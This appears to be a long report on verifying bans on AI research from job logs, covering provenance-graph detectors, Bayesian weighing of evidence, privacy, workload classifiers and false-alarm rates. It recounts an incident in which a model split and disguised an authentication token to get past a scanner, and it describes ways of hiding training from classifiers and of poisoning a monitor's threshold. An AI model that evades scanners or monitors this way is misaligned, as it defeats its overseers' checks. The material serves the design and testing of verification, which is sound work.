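According to *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025), such graphs can exceed a million lines, while technical managers surveyed about their analysts' workload wanted about 10 to 100. One remedy is to divide a long-running program into shorter units, such as one browser tab or one login session, and record dependencies within each. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020), a survey, concludes that algorithms applied after recording can only reduce the problem and that finer recording is the fundamental solution.

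A verifier would face the problem with AI agents' sessions. An agent that works for a week and reads 1,000 notes is like the browser. Logging the text given to the model at each step would help, but the model's output can depend on anything in that text, so even a perfect log would show only which notes the model could have used.

*HOLMES* (Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues, 2018) looks for whole attack campaigns in such graphs. It starts from the "kill chain", a list of seven stages that long-running intrusions tend to follow, from the initial break-in to the removal of traces. Written rules match events to stages. Most rules for later stages apply only if information has flowed from an earlier stage, so a program that reads the password file counts as a step in an attack only if information reached it from an earlier suspected step.

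To discard weak connections, HOLMES counts how many separate programs an intruder would have had to take over to control the whole flow, and ignores flows that would need more than three. A hijacked web server that starts another program needs only one takeover. If the server writes to an error log that an administrator later opens in another program, the intruder would need two.

HOLMES then scores each surviving graph. It gives every stage a severity from 2 to 10, or 1 if the stage is absent, raises these numbers to powers slightly above 1, and multiplies them. As a result, the number of stages present affects the score more than the severity of any one stage. A single critical event in the first stage scores about 13, while medium-severity events in each of the first four stages score 7,776. A verifier could score job groups this way, so five weakly suspicious steps in the right order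 would outrank one odd training run.

Milajerdi and colleagues used 20 days of logs from seven machines to test HOLMES on nine attacks that professional attackers had staged for DARPA, the US defence research agency. The highest score for innocent activity was 338 and the lowest for an attack was 608, so any threshold between them separated the two perfectly. This result is weaker than it sounds because they chose the threshold after seeing the scores.

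A two-week live test was fairer because the researchers fixed the threshold at 1,378 beforehand and did not know what the attackers planned. They observed no missed attacks, but system administrators who logged in remotely from unfamiliar addresses set off false alarms. Another two weeks without attacks produced no false alarms. However, the new threshold would have missed the attack that scored 608 in the earlier data, which was incomplete and did no harm.

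The administrators' logins matter for a verifier because administrators have permission to do many of the things an intruder does. The team migrating a model in the worked case would be in the same position. HOLMES also assumes that every attack begins outside the organisation, which gives its graphs a starting point. A verifier would lack that starting point, because a prohibited AI project would begin with authorised staff on authorised accounts.

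NoDoze, a system by Hassan and colleagues, uses rarity instead of a list of stages. It takes alerts from an existing detector, traces the events before and after each one, and scores each event higher the less often it has happened in the organisation. It combines these scores along the paths that connect the events. In one example, malware and a technician's diagnostic script make similar connections to an unusual machine, but the events around those connections differ. The script ran routine commands, while the malware made the printing service start a program that opened many files, which had never happened before in the organisation.

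Hassan and colleagues collected about a billion events from 191 computers at NEC Labs America over five days. The existing detector raised 364 alerts, 50 from attacks the researchers had staged and 314 false. With the threshold set low enough to keep all 50 real alerts, NoDoze passed 16% of the false ones, or about 50, so half of the alerts it passed on were real. It also shrank the graph for one ransomware attack from 5,948 points to 19. As with HOLMES's first result, the researchers chose the threshold knowing which alerts were real. Alerts from the staged attacks also made up 14% of the total, a higher share of real cases than a verifier could expect among its own alerts.

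### Whether such results hold up

Later evaluations have been much less favourable, although they mostly examined newer systems, many of which use neural networks to learn what normal activity looks like. Bilot and Pasquier (2025), in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, judged current detectors far from ready for real use, partly because of how researchers had counted successes. Several studies repeated the merging error in their scoring by counting every point within two steps of a real attack as malicious. This gave thousands of malicious points in data where Bilot, Pasquier and their co-workers, checking by hand, found between 41 and 123.

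*Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) shows how much credit for nearby points can raise a detector's score. The detector ThreaTrace raised 994 alarms on one data set, and its precision was 0.938 under its own scoring method. Only seven of those alarms (0.7%) were on points that ThreaTrace's own list marked as part of the attack. The rest of the score came from credit for alarms near those points. Moon and colleagues do not claim to know which list of attack points is correct.

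They also found four detectors whose developers had used the test answers to choose the version of the model or the threshold. Other systems raise an alarm whenever a score exceeds the highest score seen in a period of normal activity. If that period contains N points and nothing about the organisation changes, each later innocent point has a 1 ÷ (N + 1) chance of exceeding that highest score, so the amount of calibration data determines the false-alarm rate, even if nobody intended it to. When Moon and colleagues used only part of one detector's calibration day, its median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464.

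Detectors do worse on realistic data. Bilot and Pasquier point out that data sets from the DARPA programme, which also supplied HOLMES's test data, contain artificial background activity that is easier to tell from an attack than real work is. In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran five recent detectors on logs from customers of two commercial security services. On two real attacks, the area under the curve averaged 61% and 57%. This is the probability that a detector scores a random malicious item above a random innocent one, so guessing gives 50%. On machines where normal activity kept changing, three of the five flagged more than 23% of innocent items although no attack was under way. Xiao and colleagues' own method reduced a false-alarm rate of about 25% to about 10%.

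Training on one computer and testing on another lowered the average area under the curve by 27%, and moving between operating systems lowered it by 38%. A verifier that tuned its linking rules at one operator should expect a similar drop at another, since AI companies organise their code, accounts and job schedulers differently.

There is little direct evidence about the two older systems. Lecture slides from Sharif University, which summarise an industry measurement study, conclude that HOLMES needs significantly better precision and that its alarms contained too much material for an analyst to read comfortably. For NoDoze, *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) argues that ranking by rarity fails against attackers who use only a system's ordinary commands. That paper promotes a competing tool, but its objection is fair and applies more strongly to a prohibited AI project made up of jobs that every operator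 runs. No job in the worked case is rare, so any rarity would have to come from the combination of jobs.

### What the joined records reveal

Linking also reduces the privacy of the people and organisations whose records the verifier joins. *Carbon Filter* (2024) lists dependence on the complete stream of events among the main limitations of provenance methods. A verifier that received only the suspicious-looking records could not find a project whose records all look ordinary, so it would need access to connections among all million jobs.

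US courts have considered whether combined records deserve more protection than single ones. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, but courts had long held that people can expect little privacy on public roads, where anyone can see them. In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for nearly a month. A federal appeals court held that this was a search because a month of journeys gave a picture of the man's life that no single journey could. Reviewing the decision in *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court agreed with the result, but the majority relied on the police having physically attached a device to the car. According to Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory*, only the concurring opinions by Justices Alito and Sotomayor supported some version of the appeals court's reasoning, known as the mosaic theory.

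In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court went further. Investigators had obtained 127 days of location records from a suspect's phone companies, and the Court held that obtaining seven days or more of such records was a search that generally required a warrant. The majority emphasised how much the records revealed once compiled, though it did not adopt the mosaic theory by name.

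The legal scholar Orin Kerr objects that courts have no good way to tell when a collection of records has become a mosaic. In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court avoided the question by setting a number, seven days. An agreement on AI could also set a number, such as a limit on how many months of records the verifier may join.

None of these rulings would bind an international verifier, and they protect people more than companies. Their reasoning still applies to job logs, which show when named employees work and with whom. Just Security also notes that the US government has used mosaic reasoning to keep its own records secret, including information about people it detained after the attacks of 11 September 2001, arguing that enemies could piece the details together. The article argues that the government would be inconsistent to treat combined records as revealing when it wants secrecy and as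 harmless when it collects them. A verifier would be similarly inconsistent if it claimed that 60 dull records can expose a secret project while assuring operators that dull records expose nothing.

Operators would worry mainly about trade secrets. A competitor would learn very little from a single record of a benchmark on eight chips, but the linked graph could show which data a company uses for which model, which experiments it abandoned, how much it spent on each and when it plans a release. An operator allowed only to serve and maintain existing models has fewer research secrets to lose, but its methods for running models cheaply would still be valuable. Scher lists political repression, the suppression of legitimate research and security leakage as risks of verification, and the inspectors might come from a rival state.

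Several designs would limit what the verifier learns. In the simplest, the operator replaces the contents of each field with a hash made with a secret key. Two jobs that read the same data set would show the same string, so the verifier could link them without knowing what the data set was. It could also count how often each string appears and so discount a common library. But hashes show only exact matches, so if a project filtered its data between two experiments, the verifier would lose the connection unless the log also recorded the filtering job. The verifier would also still see the shape of the graph, and someone who knows the industry might recognise a training project from that alone.

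A stricter design keeps the records on the operator's premises and runs the linking program there. The program forms the groups, compares them with the description and returns only findings such as "one group matches five of the six steps". Human inspectors would step in only when the program found something, as in the automated code review that Scher proposes. To catch a scattered project, though, the program would have to examine the log as a whole, not file by file.

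If inspectors saw only the program's findings, they could not notice that it had split one project into four groups, because a split project and a month with no prohibited project would both produce an empty report. They also could not follow up a hunch or try another way of dividing the graph. They could not easily tell whether the operator had given the program all the records, so this design depends on the log-integrity measures described earlier.

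Disclosure in stages would recover some of that ability. After a finding, the operator would hand over only the flagged group's records. In the worked case, that would be 60 jobs, or 0.006% of the month's log, if the program had grouped them correctly. If it had merged them with every job that uses the data-loading library, it would be 6,000 jobs. To measure how often the program makes such mistakes, the verifier's staff could run a harmless practice project through ordinary accounts at the operator and check whether the program puts those jobs, and only those, in one group.

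## Weighing the evidence in one group of jobs

Suppose the linking step has correctly put all 60 jobs from the four accounts in one group. The verifier now has to estimate the probability that this group is a restricted project. The arithmetic is simple, but it is hard to find trustworthy numbers for it.

### From the base rate to a probability

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, connects the probability of a claim before and after someone takes new evidence into account. Let R mean that the group is a restricted project, N that it is not, and E the evidence in the records. Then:

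P(R | E) = P(E | R) × P(R) ÷ P(E)

The same formula holds with N in place of R. Dividing the formula for R by the formula for N removes P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, which would be awkward to estimate:

P(R | E) ÷ P(N | E) = [P(E | R) ÷ P(E | N)] × [P(R) ÷ P(N)]

The left side is the odds that the group is restricted, given the evidence. It equals the likelihood ratio (first bracket) multiplied by the odds before any evidence (second bracket), which come from the base rate. Odds of a to b correspond to a probability of a ÷ (a + b).

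In the worked case, one group in 10,000 is restricted, so the odds start at 1 to 9,999. The verifier finds five indicators in the 60 jobs. One involves a loss curve, which plots a model's error as training proceeds, and another involves a code branch, which is a separate copy of a program that developers can change without touching the released version. The ratios and the rest of the case are invented.

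| Indicator | Likelihood ratio | Product so far | Probability that the group is restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 | 0.01% |
| The same training code runs at rising model sizes | 6 | 6 | 0.06% |
| A job compares loss curves across the sizes | 5 | 30 | 0.3% |
| One unreleased code branch appears under unrelated labels | 4 | 120 | 1.2% |
| No permitted product uses the outputs | 3 | 360 | 3.5% |
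| Someone deletes the checkpoints after evaluation | 2 | 720 | 6.7% |

Multiplying the starting odds by 720 gives 720 to 9,999, or about 1 to 14. About 14 innocent groups would leave all five signs for every restricted project that does. If the two possibilities had been equally likely at the start, the same evidence would have made a restricted project 99.9% probable.

The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the base rate, which a real verifier would not know. With the same five indicators, a base rate of 1 in 1,000 gives a probability of 42%, while a base rate of 1 in 100,000 gives 0.7%. A verifier and an operator could agree on every ratio and still disagree about the case because they assume different base rates. Judges have also disagreed about whether individually weak pieces of evidence may be combined in this way, which matters when the verifier decides how to respond.

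The product should also include ratios for indicators that the verifier looked for and did not find. Suppose 60% of restricted projects and 20% of innocent groups contain ablations, and this group has none. The ratio for that absence is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, which cuts the product to 360 and the probability to 3.5%. A verifier who multiplied only the ratios for what it found would overstate its case whenever such an indicator was missing. The verifier can identify missing indicators by checking its findings against the description it wrote before the search.

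### When one indicator predicts another

As with the weights for linking jobs, multiplying the five ratios is correct only if the indicators are independent, both among restricted projects and among innocent groups. The size series and the curve comparison almost certainly aren't independent, because anyone who trains the same program at several sizes will probably want to compare the results. The following invented percentages show the effect.

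| Sign | Share of restricted projects | Share of innocent groups | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size series | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| Curve comparison | 60% | 12% | 5 |
| Curve comparison, among groups with a size series | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |
| Curve comparison, among groups without one | 15% | 5% | 3 |

The ratio of 5 is right for a verifier who knows only about the curve comparison. But most of its strength comes from what it implies about a size series, which the verifier has already counted. Given the size series, the curve comparison contributes a ratio of only 1.2. The two signs then have a combined ratio of 6 × 1.2 = 7.2 instead of 30, which lowers the product of all five from 720 to 173 and the probability from 6.7% to 1.7%. Counting the curve comparison first gives the same result, because the size series then contributes only 1.44, and 5 × 1.44 = 7.2.

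Other indicators in the list probably overlap too. People tend to delete checkpoints that no product needs, so unused outputs already make deletion likely. The linking rules in the previous section gave a lot of weight to a shared code version, so the groups they form will tend to share code anyway. The ratio of 4 for the shared code branch therefore has to come from the branch being unreleased and the labels being unrelated. The verifier should estimate that ratio from groups formed by the linking method, because random pairs of jobs would make the evidence look much stronger.

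A *Bayesian network* keeps track of such connections in a diagram. Each point stands for something that may be true or false, and an arrow runs from one point to another when the first directly affects how probable the second is. Each point has a table of its probability for every combination of true and false among the points with arrows leading to it. In the worked case, arrows would run from "restricted project" to each of the five indicators, and one more from "size series" to "curve comparison". The table for the curve comparison would hold 90, 75, 15 and 5 percent. A program can then calculate the probability of a restricted project from whatever the verifier has found, without counting any evidence twice.

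The network also needs only 13 estimates, while specifying the probability of every combination of six yes-or-no facts takes 63. It needs fewer because the verifier leaves out some arrows, and each omission is an assumption that an accused operator could challenge.

David Schum, an American scholar of evidence who studied the reasoning of lawyers and intelligence analysts, worked out what happens when such connections form a chain. He called this cascaded inference and set it out in *The Evidential Foundations of Probabilistic Reasoning* (1994). In a cascade, the investigator has a report that something happened, and the report may be wrong. Let p and q be the probabilities of the event in restricted and innocent groups, h the probability of a report when the event happened, and f the probability of a report when it did not. The report then has this likelihood ratio:

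[hp + f(1 − p)] ÷ [hq + f(1 − q)]

Suppose half of all restricted projects, and one innocent group in 1,000, contain a file that implements a banned training method. The file itself would have a ratio of 500. But an AI system reviews the code, as Scher proposes. If it reports 90% of the groups that have such a file and wrongly reports 5% of those that don't, its report has a ratio of only about 9, because nearly all its reports about innocent groups are mistakes. Even if no innocent group contained such a file, the ratio could not rise above 9.5. Cutting the reviewer's false reports to 0.5% would raise the ratio from about 9 to 77. When evidence is striking but rare, a verifier usually gains more by making the reports more reliable than by looking for even more striking evidence.

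The formula assumes that the reviewer makes mistakes at the same rate in both kinds of group. That assumption fails if an operator writes code to fool the reviewer, because h is then lowest in the restricted projects.

### Evidence that lies in the sequence

Dependence can also make two records together far stronger evidence than the product of their ratios, an effect Schum discussed as synergy. OpenAI reported an example in its July 2026 account of a long-running internal model. The model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem from the computers that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and joined them again only when its program ran, so the complete token never appeared in one place. Either piece alone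 would have a ratio close to 1, and multiplying the two ratios would still give a result close to 1, although the two steps together plainly got around the scanner.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and changed how it monitored such systems. The new monitor reviews a whole session as it develops, whereas many controls for AI assistants approve or block single actions. It looks for signs that the model is evading a limit and can pause the session until the user has looked at it. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reported that they caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that the ones they missed were all of low severity. It didn't publish catch rates or false-alarm rates, so readers can't calculate a likelihood ratio from the test. Some false alarms evidently occurred, because the company describes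 its first version as deliberately conservative and has been tuning it to interrupt users less.

The test also covered failures that OpenAI already knew about, in a model whose comments and reasoning explained that it was getting around the scanner. A verifier would instead have job records from four accounts, with labels that someone may have written to mislead it. Anthropic's offline monitoring is closer to the verifier's problem, because according to Mint it is also meant to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, but its counts of flagged transcripts do not measure how much it misses.

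Even without transcripts, a verifier could treat a particular sequence of jobs as one indicator with its own ratio. In the worked case, small training runs, an evaluation and a larger training run are each ordinary, but it is less ordinary for the larger run to repeat the settings that scored best in the evaluation a day earlier. If 40% of restricted projects and 2% of innocent groups showed that sequence, it would have a ratio of 20, even if each step had a ratio of 1.

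### Adding up many weak signals

Some differences are too slight to serve as indicators or to detect in a single record, but they might show up across 60 records. For example, jobs in a restricted project might, on average, run a little longer than their labels suggest or write slightly larger files.

Suppose the verifier gives each job a score, scaled so that innocent jobs average 0 with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. Jobs in restricted projects average d. If a group has n jobs, the total of its scores is higher by nd for a restricted project than for an innocent group. The spread of the total grows more slowly, to √n, because high and low scores partly cancel. The difference between the two kinds of group, measured in standard deviations, is therefore:

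nd ÷ √n = d√n

With d = 0.3, a random job from a restricted project would score higher than a random innocent job 58% of the time, barely better than chance. For groups of 60 jobs, the difference grows to 0.3 × √60 = 2.3 standard deviations, and a group from a restricted project would outscore an innocent group 95% of the time.

Even this is weak evidence on its own. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a group with the average total for a restricted project has a likelihood ratio of e^(nd²÷2), which here is about 15. That would raise a base rate of 1 in 10,000 to about 0.15%. A group would need about 205 such jobs to reach even odds. About 1% of innocent groups would also score as high by chance, so a verifier testing 10,000 groups would find about 100 innocent ones with scores that high.

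The square root in the formula depends on independence. If the scores of any two jobs in a group have a correlation of ρ, the difference shrinks to:

d√n ÷ √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A correlation of 0.1 between jobs is hard to notice in a small sample, but it cuts the 2.3 to 0.9. The 60 jobs then carry about as much information as nine independent ones. Adding more jobs would not help much, because the difference can never exceed d ÷ √ρ, which is 0.95 here.

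Computing jobs can be correlated for many reasons. One script may launch twenty of them, an agent may repeat a failed job until it works, and an innocent migration team may run hundreds of similar benchmarks that all take a little longer than usual. The measuring equipment can also add correlation. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current drawn by one Nvidia chip. In an exploratory check, he fitted a detector to a few minutes of one permitted run in which a model generated text. The detector flagged 11% of the rest of that run and 29% of the same kind of work on other days. To a verifier using such a detector, every job on a given day might look slightly suspicious.

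The verifier can measure this problem because nearly all groups in the log are innocent. If jobs were independent, the average scores of innocent 60-job groups would have a standard deviation of about 0.13. With a correlation of 0.1 between jobs, it would be about 0.34.

Grouping errors weaken the signal too. If the verifier splits the project into four groups of 15 jobs, the difference for each is only 1.2. If it merges the project with everything that uses the data-loading library, the 60 jobs become part of a group of 6,000, and the difference falls to 0.23.

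Finally, no number of jobs helps if d is zero. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, studied how a company could find AI agents that employees run without approval. They argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a non-AI service. They tested detectors on 24 small programs, run five times on one computer. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin. Their own tool also checked the identity of the remote service and combined it with weak signals such as configuration files and past activity. It flagged none of the twins and detected every agent in most runs. Canale and Soulis consider the test too small to rank detectors, but their argument also applies to a research ban. The twin of a restricted project might be a benchmarking team's work that runs similar code in a similar pattern, so a score based on running time and power draw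 would be nearly the same for both. Distinguishing them would require another kind of evidence, such as whether any permitted product uses the outputs.

### Where the ratios could come from

Small errors in the ratios multiply. If each of the five ratios in the worked case were 25% too high, their product would be about three times too high, and the correct probability would be 2.3% instead of 6.7%. A verifier would therefore need good estimates, and one half of each ratio is harder to estimate than the other.

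As with the linking weights, the verifier can estimate the denominator by counting how often an indicator appears in the operator's current log, since nearly all the work logged there is innocent. To estimate the numerator, it needs examples of confirmed restricted projects, and it has few or none.

Logs from before the ban are one possible source of these ratios, since new pre-training methods were legal then and the people who worked on them can say which jobs belonged to which project. If a ban would leave 1% to 10% of the research effort, as Scher guesses, a month of old logs holds 10 to 100 times as much of this research as a month of new ones. Nobody has published a test of how accurate ratios from such logs would be.

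Logs from before the ban would probably be least accurate for signs of concealment, because researchers then had no reason to hide one code branch under unrelated labels. That indicator would therefore look rare in research projects. The old logs might also overstate how often a restricted project leaves a size series, because a ban would push researchers toward smaller experiments. Even without a ban, logs only a year old might describe a different way of working. At Anthropic, the share of AI research led by its Claude model rose from under 1% to 26% in six months of 2026.

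Confidentiality is another obstacle. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to the company's internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic had the right to redact the published report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Similarly, a verifier with ratios from confidential logs could publish its conclusion, but other governments could not check the numbers behind it.

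The verifier could get examples from after the ban by planting test projects, like the practice projects that could test the linking program. Its staff could act out the development of a method that was already public, which would produce no new research, and count how many planted projects showed each indicator. The estimates would be rough, because each project takes time and chips and the verifier could run only a few. If 12 of 20 planted projects showed a size series, the true share could plausibly be from 36% to 81%, and the ratio from 3.6 to 8.1.

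Kimpson's experiments show how such tests can mislead. His monitor learned only from recordings of permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. With complete recordings, it caught all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among text generation. He then trained it on text generation alone but still used idle periods to help set its alarm threshold. Because idling was unfamiliar to the monitor, the threshold was set too high, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarms on permitted work. Training that he ran openly exposed the fault, because the working monitor flagged all of it and the faulty one flagged 0.17%.

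But the same test missed a different fault. Kimpson simulated an operator that secretly trains a model while the verifier records permitted work. When he added 18 five-second pieces of training to the 340 pieces that set the threshold, the monitor missed the best-hidden training run completely. It still flagged more than 99% of openly run training, so it would have passed the test. He concludes that a test must resemble the hidden work it stands for. A planted project whose staff don't try to hide it is like openly run training. To learn how often violators leave a size series, the verifier would have to plant projects designed by people who know its methods and try to beat them.

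### Classifiers that recognise workloads

A workload classifier uses measurements such as power draw to estimate what kind of work a chip is doing. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) presented an early version of this task, using 3,430 labelled jobs from a research computing system. The jobs, which nobody was trying to disguise, ran ten kinds of neural network, and the data included processor use, memory use and temperature over time.

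Rahman and Tajdari (2026) included disguised runs in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They collected nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier correctly identified whether a chip was training a model 98.2% of the time. It flagged 98.9% of training and 3.06% of other work, so the likelihood ratio of a flag is 0.989 ÷ 0.0306, or about 32. The absence of a flag has a ratio of about 1/88, which would be strong evidence that no training took place. Rahman and Tajdari present these as results for undisguised work, but a footnote puts the number of runs behind them at 1,396, nearly the whole collection, of which 421 were disguised.

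Over five rounds, they also alternated between developing disguises and improving the classifier. Each round went roughly the same way. The new disguises worked at least partly, and the classifier caught them all once it had learned from examples. In the last round, the people hiding the training could study the classifier. One trick was to run a copy of it and train only while the copy rated training as unlikely. After the classifier had learned from some of these tricks, it still caught only 43% to 87% of those it had not seen.

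Such evasion weakens a clean result more than it weakens a flag. If the classifier catches 43% of disguised training and its false flags stay at 3.06%, a flag still has a ratio of about 14, but the ratio for the absence of a flag rises from 1/88 to about 0.6. A clean result would therefore provide almost no evidence about an operator who had studied the classifier. The readings also come from chips that the operator controls, and Rahman and Tajdari stress that their results hold only if special hardware prevents tampering.

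Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by clamping their own probe around a chip's power cable. Their classifier separated training from other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The disguise that was hardest to detect consisted of small updates to a few add-on parameters between long stretches of ordinary use. A classifier trained on the other disguises caught 48% to 88% of it, and adding a rule that detects the dip in power during each update raised this to at least 98%. A pre-training project could hardly use this disguise, since it has to train whole models.

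Disguises also slow training by 28% to 69%. Rahman and Tajdari think slowdowns of this size would make evasion uneconomic for the largest models. The slowdown matters less for small experiments, because a project would need about three times as much chip time in the worst case, and many of the innovations Barnett studied needed so little computation that a team could triple it.

These accuracy figures may not hold even for permitted work at another site. Kimpson took two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published and tested them on his own recordings from the same type of chip. The version trained on disguises caught all three runs in which he had hidden training alongside permitted work, but it also flagged every recording of a model reading prompts, which was permitted. Its flags therefore could not distinguish hidden training from prompt reading. The version trained without disguises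 flagged only 2.4% of the prompt reading but missed the best-hidden run completely.

Even a perfect classifier could detect only that a chip is training a model, which doesn't prove that a project is restricted, because hardware benchmarks sometimes train small models too. Suppose 80% of restricted projects and 20% of innocent groups contain training under a label that does not mention it, a likelihood ratio of 4. By Schum's formula, a flag from Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would then have a likelihood ratio of about 3.6 as evidence of a restricted project, compared with 32 as evidence of training.

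### AI models as raters

An AI model could read the code, notes and messages behind a group of jobs and rate how closely they match the description of a prohibited project. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, the source of the 26% figure, already uses the company's own models in a similar way, to rate how much of each piece of research AI performed. According to Mint, the ratings draw on internal work records, including Slack messages, and range from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that an AI system may be judging work that AI produced.

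The accuracy of such ratings is hard to test because no instrument records whether an AI system "led" a task or whether a task was restricted research. The best available check concerns a simpler question, the purpose of a coding session. In a study of its coding tool, Claude Code, Anthropic had a model sort session transcripts by purpose, then compared the results with automatic records. The records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model had labelled as creating or changing code.

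That figure cannot be turned into a likelihood ratio. It is a form of precision, the share of labelled sessions that involved code changes. A likelihood ratio compares how often the model applies the label when code changed with how often it does so when code did not change. The users also had no reason to mislead the model, but people hiding a project would write their notes to mislead the rater, and an agent could write plausible innocent notes for every job with almost no effort.

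Human experts may not be a much firmer standard for checking the model. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence from Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers remained quite uncertain, even though nobody was accusing Anthropic of hiding a project.

Using one model for all the ratings also creates the correlation described earlier. If one misleading document leads the model to rate 60 jobs as benchmarks, all 60 ratings repeat the same mistake. If several different models were each given only part of the records, their mistakes would be more independent, though models trained on similar text may still misread the same document in the same way.

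## How false alarms grow with the volume of logs

The method that gave the group of 60 jobs a probability of 6.7% would run on all 10,000 groups every month. The verifier therefore needs to know how often the method makes errors across the whole log, and how that changes as operators run more jobs.

### Four measures of error

Suppose the verifier scores every group and flags those above a fixed threshold. The false-positive rate depends on the threshold and on what innocent work looks like, so it doesn't change as the log grows. The expected number of false alarms is that rate multiplied by the number of innocent groups, so it doubles when the log doubles. If the rate is f and there are N independent innocent groups, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ, which approaches 1 as N grows. Precision, the share of flagged groups that really are restricted projects, falls unless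 the number of restricted projects increases as fast as the log.

In the worked case, a false-positive rate of 1% gives about 100 false alarms a month. If the method also catches 90% of restricted projects, it flags an average of 0.9 real projects a month, so its precision is 0.9 ÷ 100.9, or about 0.9%. Inspectors would open about 112 files for each real project they found.

Lowering the rate to 1 in 10,000 reduces false alarms to an average of one a month. The chance of at least one in a given month is still 63%, so an innocent operator would almost certainly be flagged at some point in a year. The table shows how results at this rate change as the log grows, assuming that the method catches 90% of restricted projects at every log size and that every log contains one.

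| Groups a month | False-positive rate | Average false alarms | Chance of at least one | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 10% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 63% | 47% |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 10 | Over 99.9% | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 | Almost 100% | 0.9% |

If the number of restricted projects grew in proportion to the log, precision would stay at 47% in every row. That might happen if the agreement expanded to cover more operators of the same kind. It is less likely if one operator's log grows because the operator has put more AI agents on maintenance, since nearly all the extra groups would be innocent. Agents that drift into research without instructions, like those described earlier, could still add restricted projects, but nobody has data on how often that happens.

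### Searching without groups

These figures assume that the verifier tests 10,000 groups against one description that it wrote beforehand. A verifier without groups might look for any five jobs that fit together suspiciously. A million jobs contain about 8 × 10²⁷ sets of five. Even if a random set had only a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of showing the suspicious pattern, about 80 million sets would show it. Searching only within the 10,000 groups of 100 jobs leaves about 7.5 × 10¹¹ sets, which is roughly 10¹⁶ times fewer but still far too many to test without a very strict threshold.

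Leskovec, Rajaraman and Ullman, in *Mining of Massive Datasets*, a textbook, work through a similar search. A government believes that pairs of plotters sometimes meet at hotels, so it looks for any two people who stayed at the same hotel on two different days. The example makes these assumptions:

- There are a billion people, and each spends one day in 100 at a hotel.
- There are 100,000 hotels, each holding 100 people.
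- The government has records for 1,000 days.
- Nobody is plotting anything, and everyone picks days and hotels at random.

The chance that two particular people both go to a hotel on a given day is 0.01 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁴. If they do, the chance that they pick the same hotel is 10⁻⁵, so they are at the same hotel on a given day with probability 10⁻⁹ and on two given days with probability 10⁻¹⁸. There are about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs of people and 5 × 10⁵ pairs of days. Multiplying these counts by the two-day probability gives 250,000 pairs who look like plotters by chance alone. If the data also contained ten real pairs, police would have to investigate half a million innocent people to find them. Only 0.004% of the flagged pairs would be real plotters.

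Leskovec and colleagues conclude that an analyst should calculate, before searching, how many matches random data would produce. They call this rule Bonferroni's principle. If that number is much larger than the number of real cases, almost any match will be a coincidence. They leave some variations as exercises. Doubling the period to 2,000 days quadruples the number of innocent pairs to a million, because the number of pairs of days also quadruples. Requiring three shared days instead of two, over the original period, cuts the expected number of innocent pairs to about 0.08.

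The stricter rule works so well because the example's travellers behave at random. Real couples and colleagues often stay at the same hotel, and a three-day rule would flag them as easily as a two-day one. In job logs, a higher threshold likewise removes groups that look suspicious by coincidence. But a migration team whose work resembles a training project will keep scoring highly, because there is a reason for the resemblance.

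Choosing the pattern after looking at the data multiplies false alarms in the same way. A verifier that tries 100 descriptions, each with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, could get 100 false alarms a month instead of one. An analyst who browses the log until something seems odd, and then writes a description to fit it, has in effect tried every pattern that would have seemed odd, and nobody can count those. If the verifier writes its descriptions in advance, it knows how many tests it is running and can correct for that number.

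### The argument over data mining for terrorists

The hotel example comes from a real dispute. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, people noticed that four men with no connection to an airline had been learning to fly commercial aircraft at different schools. The US Defense Department began Total Information Awareness, a programme to search credit-card receipts, hotel records, travel data and much else for signs of terrorism. Congress ended it in 2003 after protests over privacy.

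Jeff Jonas, an IBM engineer, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006) that such searches could not work. Companies can predict which customers will respond to an offer because they have millions of past examples, and a wrong guess only means an unwanted letter. Terrorist attacks are too few and too varied to show a pattern, and a wrong guess could put an innocent person under investigation. Jonas and Harper preferred to start from known suspects and follow their connections. Two of the September 11 hijackers were on a US watch list in August 2001, and shared addresses and similar records linked them to other hijackers.

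A committee of the US National Research Council similarly concluded in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) that automatically identifying terrorists by data mining was not feasible, though it accepted that searching for patterns might help analysts decide where to look first.

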